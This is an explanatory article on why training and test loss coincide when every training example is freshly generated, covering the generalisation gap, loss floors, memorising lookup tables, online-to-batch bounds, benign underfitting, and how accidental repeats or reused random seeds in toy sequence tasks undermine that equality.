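# Training and test loss on fresh random data, and what toy tasks such as skip-trigram prediction show about learning

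## What are training loss, test loss and the gap between them?

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model predicts. Training loss is measured on the data used to adjust the model, and test loss on data kept back from training. Test loss is usually higher, because training also fits the model to accidental patterns in the training data. The difference between the two is called the generalisation gap, and a good part of learning theory is about explaining when it is small. Researchers can avoid the gap by generating new random examples at every training step and never reusing them. They often do this with small artificial tasks, where they wrote the rule behind the data and can check how much of it the model has learned.

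### Examples, tokens and models

An example is one input together with its target, the answer that the model should give, such as a photograph with the label "cat". The usual theory assumes that the data are independent draws from a distribution, which fixes how likely each possible example is. For real data this is an idealisation. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, point out that populations change over time, and that it is hard even to say what a random sample of spoken English sentences would be. Artificial data avoids this difficulty because a short computer program defines the distribution. For a toy experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), the researchers built sequences by choosing tokens uniformly, except that they made certain three-token patterns more common than chance.

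Language models handle text in units called tokens. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) defines them as words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and inside the model each token may be just its number in that vocabulary. In a toy task, the numbers need not stand for anything, and a vocabulary of 12 tokens is enough.

In next-token prediction, the input is a sequence of tokens and the target is the token that follows. The model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The targets are the same sequence shifted by one place, so nobody has to label the data by hand. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) notes that the first token is never a target because nothing comes before it. A sequence of 20 tokens therefore gives 19 predictions to score.

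A model here is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. Training means changing these parameters. The model gives a possible target $y$ the probability $q_\theta(y \mid x)$ when the input is $x$.

### The loss on one example

The standard loss for such a model is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct target:

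$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\ln q_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The loss is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms, and in bits when it is computed with base-2 logarithms. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 12 tokens, the correct token always gets a probability of 1/12, so the loss is ln 12, or about 2.485 nats (3.585 bits). A model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 has a loss of only 0.01 nats. A model that confidently predicts a wrong token and gives the correct one a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 nats, nearly twice that of the uniform guess.

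### Population loss, empirical loss and the gap

Averaging this loss over the whole distribution $D$ gives the population loss, which textbooks also call the risk:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)]$$

This is the quantity that researchers care about, and with real data they cannot compute it, because they do not have the distribution. What they can compute is the average over a finite set $S$ of $n$ examples, the empirical loss:

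$$L_S(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

If $S$ is the set on which the model trained, this is the training loss. If $S$ consists of new draws not used in training, it is the test loss, which estimates the population loss. For a model chosen independently of the sample, Hardt and Recht use a standard inequality to show that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than $\epsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$, where $n$ is the number of test examples. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, that probability is at most about 1 in 3,000. This bound does not apply directly to cross-entropy, which has no upper limit, but averaging over new draws still estimates the population loss. The argument fails on the training set because the model's parameters depend on those examples.

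The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss. Theoretical work uses the population loss instead of the test loss, which estimates it, so the gap becomes $L(\theta) - L_S(\theta)$. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) defines it this way for the model at the end of training. A small gap does not mean that a model is good. A model that gives 12 tokens equal probability has a loss of 2.485 nats on every training and test example, so its gap is exactly zero.

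To judge whether a loss is good, one needs to know how low it could go. Some of the loss comes from randomness in the data, which no predictor can remove. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), which applies next-token prediction to particle physics, sets out the standard decomposition:

$$L(\theta) = H + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\theta)$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution and $H$ is its entropy, which measures how unpredictable the targets are, on average, to someone who knows $p$ perfectly. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when the two agree, so $H$ is the loss floor, the lowest population loss that any predictor can reach.

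Suppose a source over the 12 tokens emits one token half of the time and each of the other 11 with probability 1/22. Its entropy is ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 22, or about 1.892 nats. A model that assigns equal probability to all 12 tokens still has a loss of 2.485 nats, so learning the true proportions can reduce its loss by at most 0.593 nats. Once a model has learned them, its population loss stays at 1.892 nats however long training continues.

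The same decomposition holds for ordinary text. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), the model's loss approaches the entropy of the language from above as its predictions approach the true probabilities. Researchers have to estimate the entropy of English, but the designer of a toy task can calculate the lowest possible loss before training starts.

### A lookup table with a large gap

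A simple lookup table can produce a large gap on a fixed dataset, meaning a finite stored set of examples that training goes through repeatedly. For example, the dataset could contain 1,000 random sequences of 20 tokens each from the 12-token vocabulary, with a target picked at random from the same 12 tokens each time a sequence is drawn. The sequences don't help predict the targets, so the loss floor is ln 12. The lookup table gives probability 0.99 to the stored target for each stored sequence, and 1/12 to every token for any other sequence.

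The table has a loss of 0.01 nats on the stored examples. There are about 4 × 10²¹ possible sequences, so a new one will almost never match a stored one, and the test loss is 2.485 nats. The gap is about 2.475 nats, almost as large as the loss from pure guessing. The training loss is also far below the floor. The population loss cannot fall below it, and a test loss can do so only slightly, through chance in sampling.

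The table nearly minimizes the empirical loss on a stored training set. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (Aitchison, 2024) shows that when each input occurs once, the predictor with the lowest empirical loss puts all its probability on the observed target at every stored point. The empirical loss doesn't constrain its predictions anywhere else.

A table that stores only answers does no better when the data follow a rule. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) includes such a table for addition modulo 113 (ordinary addition, except that totals wrap round to zero at 113). The table stored the answers to 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums. It got between 68 and 81 of the other 8,939 right, depending on which sums it had stored. That is under 1%, about what guessing among 113 answers would give.

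Real networks can fit random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and replaced the training labels with random ones. An image-recognition network with about 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but it scored 9.78% on the test images, where guessing gives 10%. With the true labels and none of the usual measures against overfitting, the same network also reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on the test images. Fitting the random labels took only a modest factor longer.

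*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this result was a problem for the classical theory. If these networks could represent only simple rules, the gap would have to be small. Random labels force the test error to be high, so the training error would also have to be high, but it was almost zero. In practice, a model with near-zero training loss on a fixed dataset may be useful or worthless, and only testing it on held-out examples can show which.

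### Two training loops

Training lowers the loss by small corrections. The computer takes a batch, a small group of examples, averages their losses, and works out the gradient, which gives the direction in parameter space in which that average rises fastest. It then moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

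In one gradient step, $B$ is the batch size and the learning rate η sets how far the parameters move. When the training set is finite, training proceeds in sweeps through it, called epochs (Bengio, 2012, *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures*). Training usually takes many epochs.

The batches can come from two places. In the first loop below, a generator produces a new batch at every step:

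```
repeat T times:
    batch = draw B new examples from the generator
    record the average loss of the model on batch
    take one gradient step on batch
    discard batch
```

In the second, the generator (or the world) supplies examples once, before training begins:

```
stored = draw n examples
repeat for each epoch:
    shuffle stored
    for each batch of B examples in stored:
        record the average loss of the model on batch
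        take one gradient step on batch
```

The first loop trains on fresh data, meaning examples drawn independently from the distribution at every training step. It has no epochs because there is no fixed dataset to go through. The second loop trains on a fixed dataset. If it stops after one epoch, it is single-pass training, which uses each example for only one update. Large language models often train in roughly this way, on a stored corpus too big to go through twice.

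Both loops use the same recording and gradient step, but they minimise different quantities. *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) makes the general point that the same algorithm minimises the empirical loss when it samples from a finite dataset and the population loss when it samples from the true distribution.

In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) compared training on repeated data with training on fresh data. They trained each network twice, with the same architecture, batch size and learning-rate schedule. One copy went through 50,000 images 100 times, and the other went through 5 million images once, so both took the same number of steps. CIFAR-10 has far fewer than 5 million images, so they made a synthetic version with an image generator. In a toy task with random tokens, the extra examples are very easy to generate.

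### Running and re-measured training loss

Both loops record a loss just before each update. This is the running training loss, which training logs normally show. The definition of the gap instead uses the re-measured training loss, $L_S(\theta)$, which we compute by freezing the current network and evaluating it on examples it has already trained on. People call both "the training loss", but they can differ a good deal.

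A gradient step helps most on the batch that produced it. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) compares the effect of single steps for several networks on CIFAR-10. The loss changed much more on the step's own batch than on the full training set or the test set. Recording each batch's loss after the update instead of before it would therefore give lower training losses, even though the network is the same.

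The loss recorded during training and the finished model's loss on the same batches can move in opposite directions. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, trained language models without repeating any data, then measured each finished model's loss on all its training batches in their original order. In one run, they cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of the steps. The loss recorded during training fell steadily after the cut, but the finished model had a higher loss on batches from this last stretch than on batches from shortly before it. The late updates were so small that those batches barely changed the parameters. Very early batches also had little lasting effect, because later updates had overwritten it, and the model did about as well on them as on unseen text.

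On a fixed dataset, during the first epoch the running training loss is measured on examples the network has not yet had a chance to fit. From the second epoch on, it is measured on repeats. This change can be visible in the log. In *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon*, Liu and Ma (2024) trained small text models on a stored dataset that they reshuffled after each epoch. The running training loss dropped sharply at the start of every epoch, then crept up until the next. They attribute this partly to the optimiser and partly to the reshuffling, which brings some examples from the end of one epoch straight back at the start of the next. The sawtooth disappeared when they drew every batch at random from the whole dataset, even though examples still repeated.

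A smooth training loss curve therefore doesn't show that the data is new, and when data is repeated, a lower curve can mean a worse model. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) trained models on varying amounts of distinct text, repeating the smaller sets more often. The models with the least distinct text had the lowest training loss because they overfitted that text. The paper uses held-out loss instead to evaluate all its models.

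## Why do the two losses coincide when every example is new?

When every batch is fresh, the running training loss and the test loss have the same expected value. The training loop records the loss on each batch before updating on it, so the new examples serve as test examples for the current network.

### The derivation

Let $\theta_t$ be the parameters just before step $t$. They depend on the random starting values and on batches 1 to $t-1$. The generator draws batch $t$ independently of all of these. Knowing $\theta_t$ therefore tells us nothing about which examples will turn up, and each new example still follows the distribution $D$. For one example this gives

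$$\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(\theta_t; x_i, y_i) \mid \theta_t] = L(\theta_t)$$

The vertical bar means that we hold the current parameters fixed and average over the possible new examples. Taking the mean over a batch of $B$ examples leaves the expected value unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\ell(\theta_t; x_i, y_i)\,\Big|\,\theta_t\right] = L(\theta_t)$$

Such an estimate is called unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero. The loss on a separate test batch is an unbiased estimate of the same number, for the same reason. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, therefore do not distinguish between training and test loss when they plot runs on fresh data.

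The argument holds for any architecture and any optimiser, even if the network has far more parameters than training examples. It still holds if an example happens to repeat, as long as the generator drew it independently each time. It also covers a single pass through a stored dataset, if the stored examples are independent draws and nobody has sorted them.

On a second pass, $\theta_t$ depends on the examples, so they no longer follow $D$ conditional on $\theta_t$. Suppose that the lookup table from the previous section starts empty and stores each target just after we record the loss on it. Throughout the first pass, the table gives every token a probability of 1/12, so the recorded loss and the population loss are both 2.485 nats. On the second pass, the recorded loss on the same 1,000 examples is 0.01 nats because the table now contains their targets, but the population loss is still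 2.485 nats.

Aitchison's formal condition is that the current example and the current weights must be independent given the true distribution. Aitchison also describes the failure as a change in distribution. From the second pass on, the batches come from the stored examples, where repeats are frequent, rather than from the distribution that produced those examples.

Bordelon and colleagues confirm the equality in a model simple enough to solve. A "teacher" produces targets from a large number of features, and a linear "student" learns to predict them from a limited number of random mixtures of those features. The researchers derive equations that describe both losses throughout training in the limit of large systems. The two losses are equal at every step when the student always gets a new batch. When it trains on a stored set of $P$ examples, the gap is of order $1/P$ early on and grows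 as training reuses the data. The losses separate later when the stored set is larger.

### The gradient is unbiased too

The same reasoning applies to the gradient. Differentiating the population loss and moving the derivative inside the average gives

$$\nabla L(\theta_t) = \mathbb{E}\,[\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta_t; x, y) \mid \theta_t]$$

Each gradient step on fresh data therefore follows a noisy estimate of the direction that lowers the population loss. Bengio observed in 2012 that a learner with a stream of non-repeating data performs stochastic gradient descent on its generalisation error, another name for the population loss. The derivation assumes independent examples, but Bengio noted that real streams usually violate this because neighbouring examples tend to resemble each other. A toy generator can satisfy the independence assumption exactly.

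Aitchison applies the result to language models trained on their data only once. Training this way should not make overfitting worse, but a model that starts out overfitted may stay overfitted if it trains only briefly.

A gradient that is correct on average does not guarantee a good final model. In the one-pass version of Bordelon and colleagues' model, the amount of stored data no longer limits performance, but training time and student size still do, and small batches add noise. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks*, show the effect of such noise by training a two-layer student on the noisy outputs of a two-layer teacher, using each example once. If the student has $L$ more hidden units than the teacher, its final error grows at least linearly with $L$. For small learning rates $\eta$, the error is roughly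 proportional to $\eta\sigma^2 L$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the teacher's noise. In one type of network they studied, the extra units should have no effect, but noise in the updates keeps disturbing them. Larger students do worse, which resembles overfitting, but the added error is part of the population loss, so the running training loss includes it too and no gap appears between them.

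### From the running loss to a guarantee

For convex losses, independence also yields a bound on how good the final model is. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The proof, which Koren, in *Beyond Online-to-Batch*, sets out in a few lines, follows the distance between the current parameters and the best ones, $\theta^*$. Write $g_t$ for the gradient on example $t$. After one step,

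$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\|^2 = \|\theta_t-\theta^*\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t\cdot(\theta_t-\theta^*) + \eta^2\|g_t\|^2$$

When we add this up over $n$ steps, all the distances cancel except the first and the last. If no gradient is longer than $G$ and the starting distance is $R$, what remains is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} g_t\cdot(\theta_t-\theta^*) \le \frac{R^2}{2\eta n} + \frac{\eta G^2}{2}$$

So far the examples could have been anything, including the same one $n$ times. Freshness enters when we take averages. Because example $t$ is independent of $\theta_t$, we may replace $g_t$ by the population gradient $\nabla L(\theta_t)$. Convexity then turns the left-hand side into a bound on the average of $L(\theta_t)-L(\theta^*)$. It also ensures that the averaged parameters $\bar\theta$ do at least as well as the average of the individual models. With the step size $\eta = R/(G\sqrt{n})$, the result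 is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[L(\bar\theta)] - L(\theta^*) \le \frac{RG}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Quadrupling the number of examples halves the bound, and the number of parameters doesn't appear in it. This kind of argument is called online-to-batch conversion because it turns a result about losses on successive examples into one about a single model's loss on the whole distribution. Hardt and Recht point out that it gives a low population loss without computing the loss on the full training set. It therefore doesn't bound the final model's loss on its own training examples.

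### Recording the loss one step too late

Recording the loss just after each update instead of just before it makes it lower, and a simple case shows by how much. Take a linear model with prediction $\theta\cdot x$ and squared loss $\tfrac12 r^2$, where the residual $r = \theta\cdot x - y$ is the error of the prediction. The gradient is $r\,x$, so one step on this example changes its residual to

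$$r' = (\theta - \eta\, r\, x)\cdot x - y = (1-\eta\|x\|^2)\, r$$

If $\eta\|x\|^2 = 0.1$, the step shrinks the residual on $x$ by 10% and the loss on $x$ by 19%. It has much less effect on other examples, changing the residual on another input $x'$ by $\eta\, r\, (x\cdot x')$. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so if $x'$ is as long as $x$, this change is typically about 0.3% of $r$. It is as likely to raise the loss on $x'$ as to lower it, so the population loss may barely move.

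The 19% gap would appear even if the model were already optimal and the residuals were pure noise. The loss recorded before each update would equal the loss floor on average, and the loss recorded afterwards would be 19% lower. A larger batch makes the gap smaller. With 256 nearly perpendicular inputs and the same learning rate, each example contributes 1/256 of the step, and its loss falls by about 0.08%.

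Standard training code avoids this mistake by default. Computing a gradient involves computing the loss first, as Bengio notes, so the loss from before the update is the natural one to log.

Re-measuring the training loss at the end has a similar effect over a whole run. Hardt and Recht work through the simplest case, in which gradient descent estimates the mean of a stream of random numbers under the loss $\tfrac12(w-y)^2$. With a step size of $1/k$ at step $k$, the parameter $w$ after $n$ steps is the average of the first $n$ numbers. If the numbers have variance 1, the lowest possible population loss is 0.5, and after 100 steps the population loss is 0.505 on average. The running training loss on the next number is also 0.505 on average. But the re-measured training loss on the first 100 numbers is 0.495 on average, because their own average fits them slightly better than the true mean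 does. This leaves a gap of 0.01 between the test loss and the re-measured training loss, even though no number was used twice in training. Bergsma and colleagues saw the same kind of dip in language models for some batches.

### Noise in a batch average

Unbiased estimates can still be noisy. If the loss varies between examples with standard deviation $s$, the average over $B$ independent examples has standard deviation $s/\sqrt{B}$. With $s = 1.6$ nats, the training loss on a batch of 256 would scatter by about 0.1 nats around the population loss, while the loss on a test set of 10,000 examples would have a standard error of 0.016 nats. Individual points of the training curve will therefore land on both sides of the test curve.

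In next-token prediction, the scatter can be larger than it would be if every prediction were independent. A batch of 256 sequences with 20 tokens each contains 4,864 predictions, but predictions from the same sequence share most of their context, so their errors may be related. It is safer to treat the batch as 256 samples when estimating the scatter.

### Curves that separate without overfitting

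If the two curves stay apart by more than the noise on fresh data, several explanations are more likely than overfitting.

People usually smooth the running training loss before plotting it, which makes it lag. An average over the last 100 steps approximates the network's loss about 50 steps earlier. If the loss is falling by 0.002 nats per step, the smoothed curve lies about 0.1 nats above the current network's test loss. The difference disappears when the loss levels off.

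Some techniques change the network or its inputs only during training. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, while testing normally uses the complete network. The running training loss is an unbiased estimate of the thinned-out network's loss, which is usually higher than the complete network's. Data augmentation, such as cropping or distorting images, gives the network altered inputs that are often harder than the originals. Both techniques tend to make the training loss higher than the test loss.

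Averaging the weights does the same. In Polyak averaging, as Bengio describes it, the network makes predictions with a moving average of its parameters from successive training steps, which cancels some of the noise from individual updates. If the test loss is computed with the averaged network and the running training loss with the latest one, the two losses come from different models.

The data can also change during the run. If a generator produces short sequences first and long ones later, each batch gives an unbiased estimate of the loss on the current mixture, but a fixed test set may have a different mixture. In some experiments, Bergsma and colleagues placed text rich in computer code in a single tenth of the training run, so they computed their loss curves on batches with a uniform mixture of both kinds of text. Related examples close together in the stream are a more serious problem,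 because they are not independent. If one batch contains the first half of a document and the next batch contains the second half, the network has just trained on text closely related to what it is about to predict, and the running training loss can come out too low.

To rule out all of these, one can freeze the current network, switch off dropout and augmentation, and run the training loop's loss code on a new batch from the current generator. The resulting loss should match the test loss up to noise. If it doesn't, one of the two measurements probably has a bug.

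### A low population loss with a large gap

In the example of the mean, the re-measured training loss came out slightly below the population loss. But a model can also do much worse on the examples it trained on than on new ones, as Koren, Livni and colleagues (2023) proved in *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They constructed convex problems in which one pass over $n$ examples brings the population loss to within order $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the best possible value, as the online-to-batch bound guarantees, but the re-measured training loss stays higher than the population loss by a constant, however large $n$ is. They call this underfitting benign because it does no harm on new data.

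In the construction, each example is a very long list of zeros and ones, and each position holds a one with probability $1/(4n^2)$. The model has a parameter for every position, starting at zero. The main part of the loss is the length of the parameter vector, counting only the positions where the example has a one. A nonzero parameter therefore adds to this part of the loss only on examples with a one in its position. Since ones are so rare, almost any model has a population loss near zero.

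The second part of the loss steers the updates, using extra parameters to track which positions have held a one in every example so far. The list is so long that such positions almost certainly exist. At each step, the gradient moves the parameter for one of them by $-\eta$. Later examples will very probably have a zero in that position, so they won't move the parameter back. The table shows the four positions whose parameters move in a run with four examples and the standard step size $1/\sqrt{n} = 0.5$. It omits the second part of the loss, whose value is tiny.

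| Example | Position moved at step 1 | Position moved at step 2 | Position moved at step 3 | Position moved at step 4 | Loss just before its own update | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The re-measured training loss is the average of the last column, 0.52. A new example has a one in any given position with probability 1/64, so its expected loss is about 0.03. As $n$ grows, the re-measured training loss approaches 2/3 and the expected loss on a new example approaches zero.

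This is consistent with the derivation. The running training loss, in the second-to-last column, is zero throughout and agrees with the tiny population loss. The damage to example 1 comes at steps 2, 3 and 4, after its loss has been recorded. By then the parameters depend on example 1, so the derivation no longer covers it. Independence guarantees that the current model does equally well, on average, on the next batch and on a test batch, but it doesn't limit how later updates affect earlier examples.

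If the loss on each example is convex, the gap can be large only when the re-measured training loss is above the population loss. Koren and colleagues show that with the standard step size, the population loss exceeds the re-measured training loss by at most order $1/\sqrt{n}$ on average. They also construct a case where the loss is convex only after averaging over examples, and one pass leaves the re-measured training loss far below the population loss.

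The original proof of this effect requires at least $2^{4n\log n}$ dimensions for $n$ examples, which is over four billion for the four examples in the table and $10^{40}$ for ten. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (2024) reduced the requirement to about $n^2$. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) then reduced it to about $n$, apart from logarithmic factors. Koren notes that this is close to the minimum, because with far fewer dimensions than examples, training and population loss must be close for every setting of the parameters. Many neural networks have more parameters than training examples, so dimension alone doesn't rule the effect out for them.

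The stronger reason for doubt is that the construction needs a loss with sharp corners, where a tiny change in the parameters can completely change the gradient's direction. For smooth losses, whose gradients change gradually, replacing one training example has only a small effect on the final model. This property is called stability, and it limits the gap. Hardt and Recht show that for convex, smooth losses with gradients of length at most $G$ and sufficiently small steps, the expected gap is at most $2G^2/n$ times the sum of all step sizes. For one pass with steps of $1/\sqrt{n}$, this comes to $2G^2/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.02 for 10,000 examples and $G = 1$. The bound also covers repeated sampling, but it grows with every step. The known bounds are much weaker for non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks, so the re-measured gap of a real network is best determined by experiment.

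Vansover-Hager and colleagues show that in the non-smooth convex setting, continuing into a second pass with the step size that was optimal for one pass can raise the population loss to a constant by the end of the second pass. In their construction, the first pass can leave a record of the whole training set in the parameters, and the loss is designed so that later updates depend on this record and move the model towards one that fits the stored examples but fails on new ones. This cannot happen during the first pass, because the parameters contain no information about examples still to come.

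## When is randomly generated data really new?

Independent draws can repeat by chance. The running training loss still estimates the population loss when they do, but a low loss is weaker evidence of generalization if the model has already trained on most of the test sequences. How often sequences repeat depends on how many different ones the generator can produce.

### Counting accidental repeats

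Suppose the generator picks each sequence uniformly from $M$ possibilities. Any two draws match with probability $1/M$, and $N$ draws form $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of matching pairs is

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2M} \approx \frac{N^2}{2M}$$

When $N$ is much smaller than $M$, almost every repeated sequence appears exactly twice, so the number of matches is also roughly the number of draws that repeat an earlier one. The count grows with the square of $N$, which is why 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not.

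With 12 tokens and sequences of length 10, $M$ is 12¹⁰, or about 6.2 × 10¹⁰. A run of 10,000 steps with 256 examples each makes 2.56 million draws, which contain about 53 matching pairs, so about one draw in 48,000 repeats an earlier one. A match becomes more likely than not by about step 1,150, when the run has covered less than 0.001% of the possible sequences. At length 20, the expected number of matches in the whole run is below one in a billion.

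There are only 20,736 possible sequences of length 4, the same number as in 81 batches. By the end of the run, each sequence has appeared about 123 times. The table shows how quickly coverage falls as sequences get longer.

| Length | Possible sequences | Average appearances in 2.56 million draws | Share of sequences that appear at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20,736 | 123 | 100% |
| 5 | 248,832 | 10 | 99.997% |
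| 6 | 2,985,984 | 0.86 | 58% |
| 7 | 35,831,808 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 8 | 429,981,696 | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 61,917,364,224 | 0.00004 | 0.004% |

$M$ must be the number of distinct sequences the generator can produce. Suppose each sequence of 24 letters consists of one random block of six letters, written four times. The block determines the whole sequence, so $M$ is 26⁶, or about 309 million, rather than 26²⁴, the number of possible 24-letter strings. The same 2.56 million draws then contain about 10,600 matching pairs.

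### Two ways to get a zero gap

The gap between test loss and running training loss is zero on average at length 10 because training almost never repeats a sequence. The gap is still zero at length 4, even though every sequence repeats many times. The lookup table from the earlier sections shows why.

Suppose the target is the sum of the tokens in the sequence, modulo 12. The table starts empty and fills during training. Its loss is again 0.01 nats on stored sequences and 2.485 nats on all others.

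At length 4, the table has stored half of all sequences by about step 56 and, on average, all of them by about step 850. Its running training loss falls from 2.485 nats to about 0.92 at step 81, 0.03 at step 400 and finally 0.01. The test loss follows the same curve, because a new test sequence is just as likely to be in the table as the next training sequence. The two curves look like those of a model that learns quickly and never overfits, even though the table cannot add at any point in training.

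At length 10, the same table has stored only 0.004% of the sequences by the end of training, so its training and test losses both stay at 2.485 nats. If a real network's loss falls in this setting, it must have learned something that carries over from one sequence to another.

The two cases differ in their re-measured training loss. At length 4, the finished table has a loss of 0.01 nats on both its training examples and new draws. Each sequence appears in training 123 times, give or take about 11, so the training examples cover the whole distribution in nearly its true proportions, and averaging over them is almost the same as averaging over the distribution. At length 10, the loss is 0.01 nats on the training examples but 2.485 on new ones. Full coverage therefore brings both the running and the re-measured training loss into line with the test loss, while an absence of repeats guarantees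 this only for the running loss.

If the targets are partly random, training must also cover the possible targets of each sequence. Suppose the target is a random token, drawn anew each time, and the table predicts the frequencies it has observed. With about 123 observations per sequence, a standard approximation gives a re-measured training loss about 0.045 nats below the loss floor, which is (12 − 1)/(2 × 123), and a test loss about the same amount above it. The gap of 0.09 nats between them is inversely proportional to the length of the run.

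So a low test loss at length 10 is evidence that the model can handle sequences it has never seen, but at length 4 a low test loss shows only that the model gives the right answers for sequences it has trained on many times. At that length, a network that has learned to add and one that has stored 20,736 answers can have identical loss curves.

A single sequence can contain both repeated and new inputs. In next-token prediction, the network predicts the sixth token from the five before it, and by the end of the run nearly all possible five-token openings have appeared about ten times each. It predicts the tenth token from the nine before it, and only 0.05% of possible nine-token openings have appeared. Averaging the loss over positions mixes the two cases, so it helps to plot the loss at each position separately. Even a new opening has familiar parts, because every pair of neighbouring tokens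 has appeared thousands of times. A generator can also produce endless new sequences from a small set of repeated hidden tasks.

### Withholding part of a small input space

An experimenter can test what a model has learned on a small input space by keeping some sequences out of training. Suppose the generator discards a random tenth of the 20,736 sequences whenever they come up. The other 18,662 appear about 137 times each. The lookup table's loss is still 0.01 nats on these sequences, but it is 2.485 nats on the 2,074 withheld ones. A network that has learned to add does equally well on both sets.

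This doesn't contradict the equality derived in the previous section, because the withheld sequences don't come from the training distribution. The gap stays at zero if the test set comes from the same restricted generator as the training data, but is about 0.25 nats if it comes from the full distribution, in which case only a tenth of the test set is new to the table. Experiments on grokking, in which networks begin to generalise long after fitting their training set, also test on withheld parts of small input spaces.

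How hard the test is depends on which sequences are withheld. When sequences are withheld at random, each one differs by only one token from some training sequences. A stricter test withholds every sequence that starts with two particular tokens. At length 10, a random test set of 10,000 sequences contains on average less than one that appeared in training, so there is no need to withhold random sequences. To test a particular combination of tokens, the experimenter still has to keep it out of training.

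A simple way to keep some of an endless generator's sequences out of training is to compute a fixed numerical code, called a hash, from each sequence and discard the sequences whose hash ends in a chosen digit. This excludes the same sequences for the whole run without storing a list of them.

### When some sequences are much more common

If sequence $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected number of matching pairs becomes

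$$\frac{N^2}{2}\sum_i p_i^2$$

which is smallest when all sequences are equally likely. Take the source from the first section, which emits one token half of the time and each of the other 11 with probability 1/22. If it draws ten tokens independently, the sum is (3/11)¹⁰, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶. The 2.56 million draws now contain about 7.5 million matching pairs instead of 53, although the number of possible sequences hasn't changed.

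The repeats are very unevenly spread. The most common sequence, which is the common token ten times over, has probability 1/1,024 and appears about 2,500 times. The 26 billion sequences that avoid the common token have a combined probability of 1/1,024, so they also account for about 2,500 draws, almost certainly all different. A model can do well on the first sequence by memorising it, but it has to generalise to do well on the others. An experimenter can separate memorisation from generalisation by grouping test sequences by how often they appeared in training and averaging the loss within each group.

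Duplication is also uneven in web text. In ClimbMix, a large collection of web text for training language models, *CMASS* (2026) found exact duplicates of 19.68% of documents shorter than 32 tokens but only 0.32% of those longer than 16,384 tokens. The texts with the most copies were mainly navigation headers, standard website phrases and the output of failed text extraction.

### When the generator repeats itself

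A computer's random number generator is a deterministic program. Its starting value, the seed, sets every number it outputs, so restarting it from the same seed gives the same "random" examples again.

This happens by accident. In the forum thread *Random seed is reset inside DataLoader?*, a user of the machine-learning library PyTorch reported getting exactly the same random values in every epoch. The user's program generated them with NumPy, a separate numerical library, inside several parallel processes that prepared the data. Posts in *Does __getitem__ of dataloader reset random seed?* explain that PyTorch creates these processes anew each epoch and that each one inherits its parent's random state. The processes can therefore also duplicate one another. If eight of them each prepare whole batches from the same state, the network gets every batch eight times in a row, and seven of the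 eight recorded losses come after an update on the same examples.

PyTorch's documentation shows how to give each process its own seed. According to *the quest for prng*, Tanel Pärnamaa examined thousands of code repositories with custom PyTorch datasets and concluded that the vast majority had this problem. *the quest for prng* describes the behaviour as a feature and not a bug. Either way, someone who believes that every example is new will be training on repeated ones.

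Suppose the generator restarts from the same seed every 1,000 steps in the length-10 task. The run then uses 256,000 examples ten times each, and from step 1,001 the running training loss is measured on repeated examples. A test set with a different seed would reveal any resulting overfitting. If the test set used the training seed, the same program would reproduce the first training batches, and the test loss would be the training loss measured again. Using different seeds for training and testing is not always enough. If the training loop seeds step $t$ with the number $t$, a test set with seed 5,000 matches the batch at step 5,000.

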